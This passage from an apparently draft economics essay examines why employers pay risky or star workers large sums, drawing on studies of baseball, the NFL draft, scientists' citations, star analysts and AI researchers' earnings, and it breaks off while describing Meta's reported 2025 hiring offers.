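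The last row shows what happens if rivals can see the result. They would pay $80,000 a year more for a proven star than for a safe worker, so the star's wage rises by $80,000 and the star gets the gain. The first employer is then no better off with the star than with a safe worker, and it never recovers the $10,000 that the first year cost.

The option to keep or dismiss an unproven worker is worth more when the employer learns quickly and has many years to benefit. In *Sorting & Investing in Employees*, a draft textbook chapter, a London bank can pay £100,000 a year to Gupta, who reliably produces £200,000, or to Svensen, who is equally likely to produce £500,000 or to lose the bank £100,000. Gupta brings in a profit of £1 million over ten years. Svensen brings in £4 million if she is a star and costs £200,000 if the bank dismisses her after a year, for an average of £1.9 million. The chapter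 does not include the profit from replacing her with another Gupta for the remaining nine years, which would raise the average to £2.35 million. If the bank needed all ten years to judge Svensen, her average profit would be £1 million, the same as Gupta's.

These profits also disappear if rivals bid up a proven star's wage. According to the same chapter, Svensen's first employer gains only if teamwork hides her contribution from rivals, or if she is more productive there than elsewhere.

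*Hiring Risky Workers* is stricter, saying that the first employer needs an advantage over rivals, such as private information or the worker's moving costs, and that the risk must be partly specific to the firm. On this account, differences in general ability provide no option value. Requiring firm-specific risk seems too strong when a contract ties the worker to the employer. In the table, an employer who could keep the star at the same wage would gain $30,000 even if the star were just as good elsewhere.

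Option value raises pay only if employers also compete for risky workers before anyone knows who is good. If several employers could each hold on to a star, they would bid up the risky worker's pay by as much as $30,000. Option value should therefore raise starting pay most where workers can choose freely among employers but find it hard to leave afterwards. Otherwise, uncertainty may count against people. *Uncertainty, Hiring, and Subsequent Performance*, a study of recruitment in American football, points out that uncertainty can hurt groups whose records predict their performance less reliably.

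### Do baseball clubs pay for risk?

Bollinger and Hotchkiss (2003), in *The Upside Potential of Hiring Risky Workers*, tested Lazear's theory on major-league baseball players, excluding pitchers, from 1987 to 1993. Their main sample has 934 observations of players in their second to fifth seasons, whose clubs still had exclusive rights to them. They compared these with 752 observations of players who had served long enough to negotiate with any club.

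Among the tied players, those whose performance varied more between seasons earned more than equally good but steadier players. A one-standard-deviation increase in variance was associated with 7 percent higher pay, or 8.6 percent for players who had never changed clubs. For players who could negotiate freely, the estimated premium was smaller, and the true premium might have been zero.

Bollinger and Hotchkiss conclude that employers pay for risk only when they have some hold over the worker, though their results do not establish this. The estimated premium per unit of variance was a little under half as large for the free group as for the tied group, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true premiums could be equal.

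They also found that the premium grew with the number of seasons played, which they took as a sign that clubs pay more for risk when they expect a longer career. But in Lazear's theory, the premium depends on how long the club can keep the player. A player gains the right to leave after about six years, and each season he plays before then leaves his club less time with him, so the theory implies that the premium should shrink over those years.

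A more basic problem is that a player whose results swing from year to year resembles Dan more than Eve, because a club can't keep his good seasons and discard the bad ones. The study also measured only what clubs paid, not whether the risky players turned out to be worth it.

### Buying a better chance of winning

An employer may also pay a great deal for someone who barely changes its prospects, if the prize is large enough. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of winning a market worth $1 trillion, and one more engineer would raise this to 10.01 percent. She is worth

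$1 trillion × 0.0001 = $100 million

to a risk-neutral company.

The company may bid even more if its only rival also wants her. If she joins the rival, the company's chance falls to 9.99 percent. Hiring her rather than losing her is then worth 0.02 percentage points, or $200 million. As with Frank's lawyer, much of this gain is taken from the other side.

The calculation is correct but very sensitive to a number that nobody can measure. If she raises the chance by 0.001 points instead of 0.01, she is worth $10 million. Detecting a difference of 0.01 points would require tens of millions of races with her and tens of millions without her, and the company will run only one. An executive can therefore justify almost any salary by choosing a slightly larger number.

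### The winner's curse

The winner's curse can be expensive even when no employer is biased. Say a player is worth $10 million to any club, and each club's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $5 million and $15 million, so every club is right on average. But the highest of four estimates averages $13 million, and the highest of nine averages $14 million. If the clubs submit sealed bids equal to their estimates, the winner overpays on average by $3 million when there are four clubs and $4 million when there are nine.

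Clubs should therefore bid less than they think the player is worth, and even less when there are more rivals. The problem is milder in open bidding because the winner only has to beat the second-highest estimate, which averages $11 million with four clubs and $13 million with nine.

FanGraphs' *Free Agent Contracts and Auction Theory* compares signing a baseball free agent to bidding for a sealed envelope whose contents nobody knows. The comparison works if the player is worth about the same to every club. If one club badly needs a shortstop and the others don't, the highest bidder may be the club with the most to gain, and it need not have overpaid, as it would under the winner's curse.

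Michigan Public reports that the economists James Cassing and Richard Douglas found the winner's curse among baseball's free agents. Burger and Walters (2006), in *The Existence and Persistence of a Winner's Curse*, checked this with better measures of players' worth. They did not find that clubs lost money on average on the earliest free agents, but they found that clubs failed to lower their bids enough in response to information they already had, especially about risk. This problem persisted among players signed in the late 1990s.

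Later work also suggests that clubs overlook useful information. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2016) describes two models built by its researchers Barnes and Bjarnadóttir. One predicts what a free agent will be paid, using his past performance and other facts such as his previous salary. The other predicts only how well he will play, converted into dollars. By comparing the two predictions, the researchers could identify players who later did better or worse than their pay implied. This should have been much harder if clubs had used all the available statistics.

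### Overconfidence in the American football draft

Employers can overpay even without an auction if they trust their own judgement too much. The National Football League's annual draft is a good place to test this, because clubs take turns choosing young players and everyone can see how those players turn out. The worst club of the previous season chooses first. Clubs can trade their turns, known as picks, and the trades show how much they will give up to choose earlier.

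Massey and Thaler (2013), in *The Loser's Curse*, estimated the price of draft picks from 407 trades between 1983 and 2008. Using only trades of picks within the same year, they found that clubs valued the tenth pick about half as much as the first, and the last pick of the first round about a fifth as much. Massey and Thaler estimated what players were worth from the pay of experienced players with similar records. They then subtracted what drafted players earned in their first five years, using nearly 18,000 player-seasons from 1994 to 2008.

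The average first-round player was worth about $1.02 million a season more than he was paid, and the average second-round player $1.17 million more. Players picked first were the best on average, but their salaries were so high that clubs gained less from them than from any other first-round pick.

Clubs judged players reasonably well in general. Half of the seasons that earned selection for the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game, came from players drafted 25th or earlier. But clubs were poor at making the fine distinctions they paid for. A player turned out better than the next one drafted at his position only 52 percent of the time.

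Massey and Thaler also worked out what would have happened if clubs had traded a first-round pick for two later ones at the usual exchange rate. Across 8,526 possible trades, the two later players together started an average of 5.4 more games a season than the original player. For most first-round positions, they were just as likely as that player to produce a Pro Bowl season.

Trading up might still make sense if a club knew something special about a player. Massey and Thaler compared 221 players whom clubs had traded up to get with 3,409 others. After adjusting for draft position, they found that the players clubs had traded up for did no better.

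Psychologists have found that people make more extreme predictions than their evidence supports, and that experts become more confident as they gather more information. Both findings fit the draft, where clubs spend months studying players. Clubs gave up too many other picks to get the players they wanted, but this doesn't show that overconfidence makes clubs overpay young players. On average these players earned less than they were worth, because they could sign only with the club that drafted them and the league limited their pay.

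Massey and Thaler suggest that if companies predict executives' performance as badly as NFL teams predict players', economists would need to reconsider results such as Gabaix and Landier's. Gabaix and Landier's model uses expected talent, so bad predictions would be a serious problem for it only if companies didn't realize how bad their predictions were.

### When the aim is a rare star

In *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, Brill and Wyner (2024) use data from 2013 to 2023 to confirm that early picks still bring clubs less average value for money. But they argue that clubs may be right to pay for them if they want a player who can win a championship rather than the best average value.

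Suppose the first pick in a draft has a 10 percent chance of producing a player who can transform the club, and each of two later picks has a 3 percent chance. The two later players may start more games between them, but the chance that at least one can transform the club is only about 6 percent. A club that cares only about winning the title should keep the first pick rather than trade it for the other two.

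Massey and Thaler had tested a version of this argument. They doubled the estimated value of the seven or so players a year who made every major all-star team, and the later picks in the first round still offered better value. Clubs that traded picks well by Massey and Thaler's measure also won more games, although they may have been better run in other ways too. Brill and Wyner's argument still has some force, because a player can make the Pro Bowl without being good enough to turn his club into champions. Better statistics on players can't settle the dispute, because it is about what clubs want.

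In a newer study of the NFL draft by Shaffer and Shaffer, players picked in the last third of the first round performed no better than those picked in the first third of the second, according to The Brighter Side of News' *NFL teams may be overpaying to move up in the draft*. Spill's *How NFL Draft Position Overpromises Player Potential* describes the sample as 2,544 players drafted from 2011 to 2020, with performance grades from their first four seasons. Shaffer and Shaffer also report that the first pick's contract in one recent year was worth almost $49 million over four years, while the thirtieth pick's was worth less than a third of that.

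Quarterbacks are especially hard to judge. *Catching a draft* found only a weak correlation between clubs' draft-day evaluations of quarterbacks and the players' later performance, and many of the factors that raised a quarterback's draft position were unrelated to how well he later played.

### Paying for past luck

Employers can make a similar mistake with people who already have a record. In a simple model where luck follows a bell curve, Mukoyama (2005), in *Models of Wage Dynamics*, gives a rule for updating an estimate of someone's ability:

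new estimate = (h × old estimate + latest result) / (h + 1)

Here h is the number of years of results that would tell the employer as much as it already knew. Suppose a bank expects a trader to make $1 million a year, and h is 3. The trader then makes $5 million in one year. The bank should now expect (3 × 1 + 5)/4, or $2 million a year. A rival bank that pays as if the trader will make another $5 million overpays by $3 million because it mistakes luck for skill.

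An employer should give one spectacular result even less weight if luck is heavy-tailed, but more if talent is. An employer who doesn't know which is heavy-tailed can't easily judge how much weight to give a single success.

The people who choose players have the same problem with their own reputations. Massey observes that one or two successful picks can establish a football manager's reputation, and hypothesizes that such success is largely chance. Consistent with this, Paine finds in *NFL Teams Still Can't Beat the Draft* that clubs that get unusually good players for their draft positions tend not to do so again. Paine therefore calls the draft an efficient market. Both this conclusion and Massey and Thaler's apparently opposite finding can be right, because clubs may be unable to outguess the draft order and still give up too much to move up in it.

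### Who bears the risk

If an employer pays for expected output and the worker then fails, someone must bear the loss. Harris and Holmstrom (1982), in *A Theory of Wage Dynamics*, assume that workers dislike risk and employers don't mind it. This is plausible because a worker has one career, while a large employer has many workers whose good and bad luck partly cancels out. In their model, both sides learn how good the worker is by watching results. The employer can promise future pay, but the worker can leave for a better offer.

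Under these conditions, the best contract never lowers pay and raises it only when the worker's market value is higher. The risky worker who produces either $180,000 or nothing has an expected output of $90,000 a year. If a failure can't be replaced, the first-year wage in Mukoyama's two-period version of the model is $60,000, so the worker in effect pays $30,000 for insurance against failing. In the second year, a star gets $180,000, because rivals would pay that much, and a failure still gets $60,000. The employer makes $30,000 on average in the first year and has an even chance of losing $60,000 in the second, so it breaks even.

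Uncertainty about ability can lower starting pay as well as raise it. In Lazear's model, the first employer keeps some of the gain from a star, so it will pay extra at the start. A star in Harris and Holmstrom's model can take the whole gain to another employer, so the first employer has to cover the cost of protecting workers who turn out to be less able by paying less at the start.

*Are Starting Wages Reduced by an Insurance Premium for Preventing Wage Decline?* (2015) used data on almost the entire Portuguese labour force to test whether workers accept lower starting pay in return for insurance against a fall in wages. It found no sign that they do, and called the prediction "unequivocally rejected". It interpreted the results instead as evidence that employers compensate people for the financial risk of getting an education. Insurance probably matters even less to someone who is already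 rich, but the Portuguese data can't show this because few of the people in them were stars.

### Why a headline sum can overstate pay

A guaranteed salary leaves the risk with the employer. Shares, vesting and performance conditions shift some of it to the worker. Under vesting, an employee receives promised shares in instalments and loses the rest if they leave.

Suppose newspapers report a job offer as $100 million. It consists of $10 million in cash on signing, $15 million in shares at the end of each of the next four years, and $30 million if a project meets its target. If the share price doesn't change, someone who leaves or loses the job after one year gets $25 million, and someone who stays for four years but misses the target gets $70 million. If the target has a one in three chance of being met, someone who stays gets $80 million on average, or $20 million a year. Comparing the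 reported $100 million with a colleague's annual salary would make the ratio between their pay look five times as large as it is.

Vesting can also create the option value that Lazear described. After the first year, a star would lose $45 million in shares by leaving, so a rival has to offer that much to make up for the loss. If the hire turns out badly, the company can end the contract and keep those shares.

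Contracts in American baseball are guaranteed, so a club that signs a player for several years has to pay him even if he plays badly. In American football, according to Massey and Thaler, only the signing bonus was guaranteed in the years they studied. A football contract and a baseball contract with the same headline value could be worth very different amounts to the player.

Some employees value stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, at more than their standard price. Hallock and Olson (2006), in *The value of stock options to non-executive employees*, studied when employees of one large company used their options, and estimated that most valued them at more than the Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price options, would give. Such employees will accept options in place of an amount of cash larger than the formula's value. This differs from what might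 be expected with shares, which a risk-averse employee might value at less than the market does.

Paying in shares also lets a company pay most when it can best afford to. If a company has a 10 percent chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and a 90 percent chance of becoming worth nothing, giving an engineer 0.01 percent of its shares is worth $10 million on average, but $100 million if the company succeeds. A newspaper could accurately report the offer as either amount.

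## How unequal is researchers' output, and can it be predicted?

If all researchers produced about the same amount, no employer would have a reason to pay one of them many times as much as another. But unequal output doesn't show why employers pay some researchers so much more. An employer may be paying for a researcher's record because it expects the best people to stay the best, or for a chance of a breakthrough because it expects results to differ enormously in ways nobody can foresee. Scientists are good subjects for testing both expectations, because they publish what they find and cite the work they use.

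### A few people write much of the science

In 1926, Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of scientists who write n papers is proportional to 1/n². So for every 100 who write one paper, 25 write two, 11 write three and one writes ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the roughly 6 percent of scientists who write at least ten produce about 45 percent of all papers.

Output is similarly concentrated in modern data. In *Top performers and top journals*, Kwiek and Roszka (2026) report that among 144,314 Polish scientists who published between 1992 and 2021, the top 1 percent produced about 10 percent of the country's output and the top 10 percent produced about half. These shares hardly changed over the three decades. Kwiek had earlier found that the top tenth produced about half of all publications across 11 European countries.

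The Polish shares imply that someone in the top 1 percent writes ten times as many papers as the average scientist, but only a little over twice as many as others in the top tenth. Paper counts therefore don't justify paying one good scientist a hundred times as much as another. The gap may be wider for the best work, since Kwiek and Roszka found that top performers differed from other scientists almost entirely in how much they published in the most prestigious journals. However, their productivity measure gives extra weight to those journals, which may explain part of the difference.

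Figures from industry are older but similar. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* cites research from the 1990s in which the top 1 percent of inventors were five to ten times as productive as the average inventor, and star programmers were eight times as productive as average ones.

### How modest advantages multiply

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, tried to explain such gaps in 1957. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on an ecology blog, describes his reasoning. To publish a paper, a researcher has to find a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal asks for. A researcher who fails at any step produces no paper, so Shockley multiplied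 the eight abilities instead of adding them.

| Advantage in each of the eight abilities | Output compared with the average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.08 times |
| 10% | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 4.3 times |
| 50% | 25.6 times |

If researchers' output is the product of many independent factors, it follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most researchers then produce little and a few produce a great deal. Shockley found this pattern when he counted papers and patents in laboratories and universities.

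In Rosen's theory, a large market magnifies a small difference in talent. In Shockley's model, output can differ greatly without any market, but only if some researchers have fairly large advantages. A researcher who is 1 percent better at everything produces only 8 percent more.

People who excel at all eight abilities are also rare. If the abilities were unrelated, only one researcher in 256 would be above average in every one. Someone who is 50 percent better than average at all eight produces 25.6 times the average output, but someone who is that good at seven and half as good as average at the eighth produces only 8.5 times the average. A laboratory can make up for such a weakness by giving that step to a colleague, so a good team may be able to replace a star.

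Shockley thought laboratories should pay their best people more, because their output could be ten times the average while their salaries were only 50 to 100 percent higher. If an average researcher costs $100,000 a year and writes one paper, and a star costs $200,000 and writes ten, the star's papers cost $20,000 each. Competing employers should bid up the star's salary until the bargain disappears, but Shockley blamed rigid salary scales for preventing this.

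### A lasting factor and a great deal of luck

Productive scientists tend to stay productive. *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2024) followed Polish scientists for up to 40 years and sorted them into ten classes by output. Scientists almost never made radical moves up or down these classes between assistant and associate professorship.

The value of a single paper is much harder to foresee. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, examined 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and counted each paper's citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Physicists tended to write it early or in mid-career, but only because they wrote more papers then. If a physicist has published 30 of an eventual 50 papers,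 there is a 60 percent chance that the most-cited one is already out.

Random timing doesn't mean that all physicists are equally good. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper draws its citations from the same lottery, and it failed to reproduce the differences between physicists. They then gave each physicist a lasting personal factor, Q:

citations = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the project, drawn separately for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. If a physicist with a Q of 3 draws a p of 10, the paper gets 30 citations.

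Both Q and p are roughly log-normal. In logarithms, the variance is 0.93 for p, which represents luck, and 0.21 for Q, so luck accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in individual papers' citations. Suppose one physicist has a median Q and another has a Q one standard deviation higher, or about 1.6 times as large. The second physicist's next paper has only a 63 percent chance of getting more citations than the first's. If each writes 20 papers, there is a 93 percent chance that the second's typical paper gets more citations than the first's.

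Q matters more for rare successes. By the same figures, a physicist with a median Q has about a 0.5 percent chance of any given paper being among the most-cited 1 percent. A physicist two standard deviations above the median, whose Q is 2.5 times as large, has about a 5 percent chance. An employer that cares only about breakthroughs could reasonably value the second physicist's papers at ten times the first's. The higher pay would reward known talent, but it would also be a bet, because about 95 percent of the second physicist's papers will not be breakthroughs.

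Predicting output depends on whether the employer can measure Q. Sinatra and colleagues estimate that the error in Q is below 10 percent after 20 papers. The variances in their model imply an error closer to 20 percent, though they may have defined error differently. They also used the first 20 papers of physicists who wrote at least 100 to predict a later citation score. For 71 percent of these physicists, the actual score was within two standard deviations of the prediction. If the model were exactly right, about 95 percent would have been.

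Q appeared stable over a career. For 95 percent of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the difference in Q between the first and second halves of their careers was small enough to be chance. Q was also better than total citations or number of papers at identifying Nobel laureates. But Sinatra and colleagues don't know where it comes from. It could reflect education, a famous employer or a fashionable field as well as talent. Their main sample also leaves out everyone who gave up research early. Recent graduates don't have 20 papers for an employer to judge them by, and they may not stay in research for 20 years.

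### When the timing is not random

Later research found an exception to the random-timing rule. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 faculty members at American universities before and after they received tenure, a job for life. They tended to publish their most-cited paper early, before tenure. The rule held in comparison groups of researchers who were not on a tenure track.

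Faculty members' publication rate rose steeply and usually peaked the year before tenure. This happened whether they received tenure six years after their doctorate or fourteen, so ageing probably doesn't explain it. After tenure, output stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology and fell in subjects such as mathematics and sociology. Faculty members also took up more novel and risky work, but produced fewer highly cited papers. A record built while competing for a permanent job may therefore overstate what someone will produce once their pay is guaranteed.

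*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu and colleagues, 2017) found that artists, film directors and scientists produced their most successful works close together, a pattern that disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the works. These streaks could come at any point in a career, and people produced better work during them but not more of it. A follow-up, *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), found that a streak typically began when someone who had been trying many topics or styles settled on one.

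Hot streaks are compatible with the finding that a scientist's best paper can come at any time, because a streak can also come at any time. But they make the timing of a job offer important. Suppose a scientist writes 40 papers, including a streak of eight in a row. Each paper in the streak has a one in four chance of being a hit, and each of the others has a one in forty chance. The average over the career is 7 percent. Just after a hit, the next paper's chance is about 17 percent, because the scientist is probably in the streak. Eight papers later it is only about 4 percent, because the streak has probably ended. An employer that pays for the hit but needs several years to set up a laboratory could miss the rest of the streak.

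### Does recognition create success?

Citations would be a poor guide to future output if scientists cited famous people only because they were famous. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of recognition to attract more recognition. This effect is hard to measure because famous scientists may also write better papers.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang addressed this problem in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*. They counted citations to papers that biomedical scientists had published before becoming Howard Hughes Medical Investigators, a prestigious appointment. The appointment could not have improved papers already in print, so if their citations rose relative to those of similar papers by scientists who were not appointed, the likely reason was the appointees' new status.

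Citations rose, but the effect was small and brief. It was larger for papers of uncertain quality and for winners who had been less well known. Azoulay says in MIT News that it was much more pronounced when there was more reason to doubt "the quality of the science or the scientist". Similarly, popularity had a large effect in the experiment with songs by unknown bands, where listeners had little information besides earlier downloads.

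The result suggests that fame adds little to an established scientist's citations, which makes their record more trustworthy. It gives less reason to trust the records of newcomers. It also covers only one way that success can lead to more success. A prize brings money, equipment and better students, which can lead to better work later, and a study of old papers can't detect that effect.

Sociologists have tested this broader kind of advantage by asking whether scientists' output becomes more unequal as they age. Kwiek and Roszka cite work from 1974 that attributed some of the inequality to accumulating advantages, though these could not explain why the youngest scientists already differed. Tripodi and colleagues found that differences in publication rates shrank until the year before tenure and grew again afterwards. Accumulating advantage alone would not produce that shrinking, so incentives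 must matter too.

### What other scientists lost when a star died

A scientist's own record leaves out any help she gave to others. Measuring that help requires seeing what changes when she is gone. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57, and followed the medical-school faculty who had written papers with them.

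The sample has 5,267 pairs of a star and a collaborator, about 47 per star. The researchers matched each collaborator with a similar scientist whose own star co-author was still alive, then compared how the output of the two groups changed. They gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. Because the deaths were unexpected, collaborators could not have prepared for them, and a star's declining health could not have slowed everyone's work beforehand.

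After a scientist died, collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The fall became clear only after three or four years, which suggests that grief was not the main cause. Later studies of scientists' deaths have also found a lasting decline.

Stars seem to have helped their collaborators more through ideas than through connections. The loss of a star did more harm to collaborators whose research was closer to the star's, and output fell by 12.2 percent among the quarter whose topics overlapped most. Losing a heavily cited star also did more harm than losing a less cited one, while the size of the star's grants made no clear difference. Collaborators lost no more if the star had recently sat on the panels that award federal grants, and former trainees did not suffer more than others.

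A loss of 5 to 8 percent across 47 collaborators equals the entire output of two to four of them. This estimate is somewhat too high, because it counts twice any paper that two collaborators would have written together. Even so, the loss may be as large as the star's own output, since the star had published 140 papers and the average collaborator 88. Counting only a star's own papers could therefore miss about half of her contribution.

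Her marginal product could still be lower than this, because the study followed only her collaborators. Other scientists may have moved into her field and made some of the discoveries that she or her collaborators would have made.

An employer also can't expect to receive all the benefits of a star's help, since collaborators at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere. A company competing for a star will pay only for what she adds to its own research, even if she also helps researchers elsewhere.

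### Do stars perform as well after changing employers?

A firm that hires a star from a rival is betting that her performance will move with her. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, tested this on 1,052 leading stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They defined stars as analysts whom professional investors had voted among the best in their industry in an annual magazine ranking.

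Analysts seemed able to work anywhere. When they changed banks, they usually stayed in New York, covered the same industry and served the same clients. Of the people on Wall Street interviewed for the study, 85 percent said that an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer.

But performance fell by about 20 percent on average after a move and was still below its old level five years later. The size and length of the drop depended on the banks involved.

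| Type of move | Share of moves | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | Largest fall |
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | Lower for two years |
| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | Often no fall |

The employer's resources and the analyst's team seem to explain a good part of an analyst's performance. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found no significant decline among analysts who moved to the biggest banks or among those who brought colleagues with them. If other analysts declined after moving only because banks may recruit just after an unusually good year, when the next year is likely to be worse wherever they work, then analysts who moved to the biggest banks should have declined as well.

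The comparison isn't perfect, because the analysts who move up may be the ones who are still improving. Investors also reward service and accessibility in their votes, and these depend on the bank's sales staff as well as on the analyst. Groysberg notes in IESE Insight's *Transferable skills?* that female stars were an exception and often did as well after moving as before. He attributes this to their relying less on networks inside the firm and choosing new employers more carefully.

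If part of a star's performance depends on her current employer, other employers have less reason to bid for her. Suppose an analyst is worth $5 million a year to her present bank and would be worth 20 percent less to a similar one. The rival will offer at most $4 million, so her present bank can keep her for slightly more than that and gain nearly $1 million a year. Lazear's theory of risky hiring requires the current employer to have this kind of advantage over rivals.

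Banks often hired stars anyway. Their share prices fell by an average of 0.74 percent when they announced the hire, which cost shareholders about $24 million. Star analysts earned $2–5 million a year at the time, so even three years of wasted salary would not explain the loss. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria suggest that investors expected the bank to go on to overpay for more people. Prudential Securities, for instance, hired 12 star analysts in five months in 1987 and had fired a quarter of them by 1988.

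Other studies find that a new star can make existing staff less productive. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* describes research on British corporate-law firms from 2000 to 2017, in which departments that hired a star did worse the following year than those that did not. Another study found that existing analysts, especially lower-ranked ones, performed worse after a star joined them. In American football, wide receivers, who must coordinate with teammates, played worse after changing clubs, but punters, who mostly kick the ball, did not.

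Company researchers, like football receivers and unlike kickers, probably depend heavily on their teammates. Kehoe and Tzabbar (2015), in *Lighting the Way or Stealing the Shine?*, studied 456 biotechnology firms from 1973 to 2003. Star scientists raised their firms' output but made it harder for other innovative leaders to emerge. Firm productivity and leadership by other scientists were both greatest when the star had broad expertise and collaborated often. Firms with good prospects may attract stars more easily, so the stars may not have caused all of the extra output.

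Stars seem most useful to a company when they know something that few others do. Zucker, Darby and Armstrong report in *Commercializing Knowledge* that after a scientific breakthrough, the academic stars who make most of the discoveries determine what technology a biotechnology firm develops. Companies find it harder to get value from stars they don't employ. According to *Reaching for the Stars*, academic stars who collaborate with firms have little time, may not care much about commercial success, and can pass knowledge to competitors.

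### What papers and citations miss inside a company

Most of the evidence on researchers' output comes from universities, where publishing is the point of the job. A company also needs people who keep equipment running, improve a colleague's design or stop a bad project early. A researcher may save her employer $50 million by showing that a drug won't work, without publishing a paper about it.

Citations also don't measure profit. If a competitor uses a company's published method, the researcher who published it gains a citation and the company may lose a sale. Kwiek and Roszka point out that citations depend partly on the author's reputation and the journal's prestige, neither of which makes a product work better.

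Patents come closer to measuring commercial value, but a patent count gives an invention that changes an industry the same weight as one with little commercial value. The American Institute of Physics (1991) published an account of an industrial group of about 75 researchers who had roughly 10,000 ideas over a decade. They wrote up about 1,000 of these as invention memos and applied for 100 patents. About ten of the inventions were commercially significant, and one changed an industry. With only one such invention, it is also almost impossible to tell whether its inventor was the best of the 75 researchers or the luckiest.

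Giving credit for joint work is harder still. Lab Manager describes a study of American hedge funds in which people who worked with a star got less credit when a fund did well and less blame when it did badly. If research managers judge joint work the same way, a star's reputation will rise too much after successes and fall too much after failures.

A researcher's current employer can correct for some of this, because it sees the memos, the abandoned projects and who solved which problem. Rival employers see mostly papers, patents and reputation, so they are more likely to overpay for someone whose colleagues did much of the work and to overlook someone whose best work was never made public.

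## How much are AI researchers paid, and what do they add?

Few people outside a company know what its AI researchers earn, and most of the figures in circulation come from press reports about a handful of people. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) provide much broader evidence in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* by linking the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to official records of their US earnings.

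### Pay in official records

Akcigit and colleagues used a large database of academic papers and counted authors as AI researchers if their main field of publication was AI or a closely related topic. They then looked for these researchers in US Census Bureau data by name, place and employer. The data, which come from employers' unemployment insurance reports, show each person's employer and earnings every quarter from 2001 to 2021. They also cover researchers who have stopped publishing and so drop out of studies based on papers alone.

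In 2001, an AI researcher in industry needed to earn $595,000 a year to be in the top 1 percent. By 2021, that threshold had risen to $1.94 million. For AI researchers at universities, it rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. (All figures are in 2015 dollars. In 2021 prices, $1.94 million is about $2.2 million.) The gap between industry and universities grew about fivefold, from roughly $300,000 to $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by 75 percent.

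The $1.5 million is the difference between the two thresholds. The abstract calls the academics "comparable" to the top 1 percent in industry, but the study ranks each group separately and doesn't match each industry researcher with a similar professor. Some of the gap may exist because the people companies would pay most have already left the universities.

The earnings data include shares that employees have received and stock options they have exercised, but not unexercised options or later gains in the share price, so top pay in industry was probably higher than the data show. For university researchers, the data cover only their main job, although a growing share of their income came from second jobs.

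Below the very top, AI researchers' pay was less unequal than the headlines suggest. Men doing AI research in industry earned $158,000 on average in 2011–2021. The figure for top earners was $450,000, apparently the threshold for the top tenth. That is 2.8 times the average, close to the ratio of 2.6 for musicians and well below the 4.9 for actors. The threshold for the top 1 percent in 2021, however, was about twelve times the $158,000 average.

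These figures end before ChatGPT appeared and the huge offers of 2025. Even newer data of this kind might not show those offers clearly. The study covers about 18,000 AI researchers in industry from 2011 to 2021, so the top 1 percent is fewer than 200 people. If ten of them had received $100 million each, the top 1 percent threshold would hardly have moved, because it is the pay of the lowest-paid person in the group.

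### Larger firms, fewer papers

The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. After 2017, the share of university AI researchers under 40 who moved each year to firms with at least 1,000 employees that were at least 20 years old rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the share who moved to other firms stayed at about 2.6 percent.

Some of this change may come from how the study defines an established firm. Google turned 20 in 2018, so a researcher who joined it in 2016 might count as going to a younger firm, and a researcher who joined in 2019 as going to an established one. Meta, founded in 2004, was still too young to count as established when the data ended. None of the study's ten main findings compares pay at large and small firms. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago nevertheless describes superstar pay in AI as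 "concentrated in large, compute-rich organizations" in its summary of the study, which is plausible.

For most researchers, leaving a university brought a much smaller raise than the $1.5 million gap implies. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left for industry between 2004 and 2018 with people of similar age and field who changed jobs within academia. This is fairer than comparing them with people who didn't change jobs, because a new job often brings a raise anyway. Three years later, those who had gone to industry earned 63 percent more than those who had moved within academia. For scientists in all fields, the difference was 23 percent.

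The researchers who went to industry also wrote about 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 percent more patents. The increase in patents is so large partly because few academics patent anything. The chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing any paper fell by 30 points, or about a third. These figures imply that roughly 60 percent of the researchers who moved still published in a given year, and that fewer than one in five obtained a patent.

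So the study shows a change in what researchers produce, but counts of papers and patents can't show whether their work became more valuable.

### The offers of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a new AI group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and tried to hire researchers from its rivals. Meta did not publish the contracts, but press reports described packages of up to $300 million over four years. The package for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, was reportedly worth $200 million over several years. Matt Deitke, a young researcher who had left a doctoral programme, reportedly received an offer of $250 million over four years.

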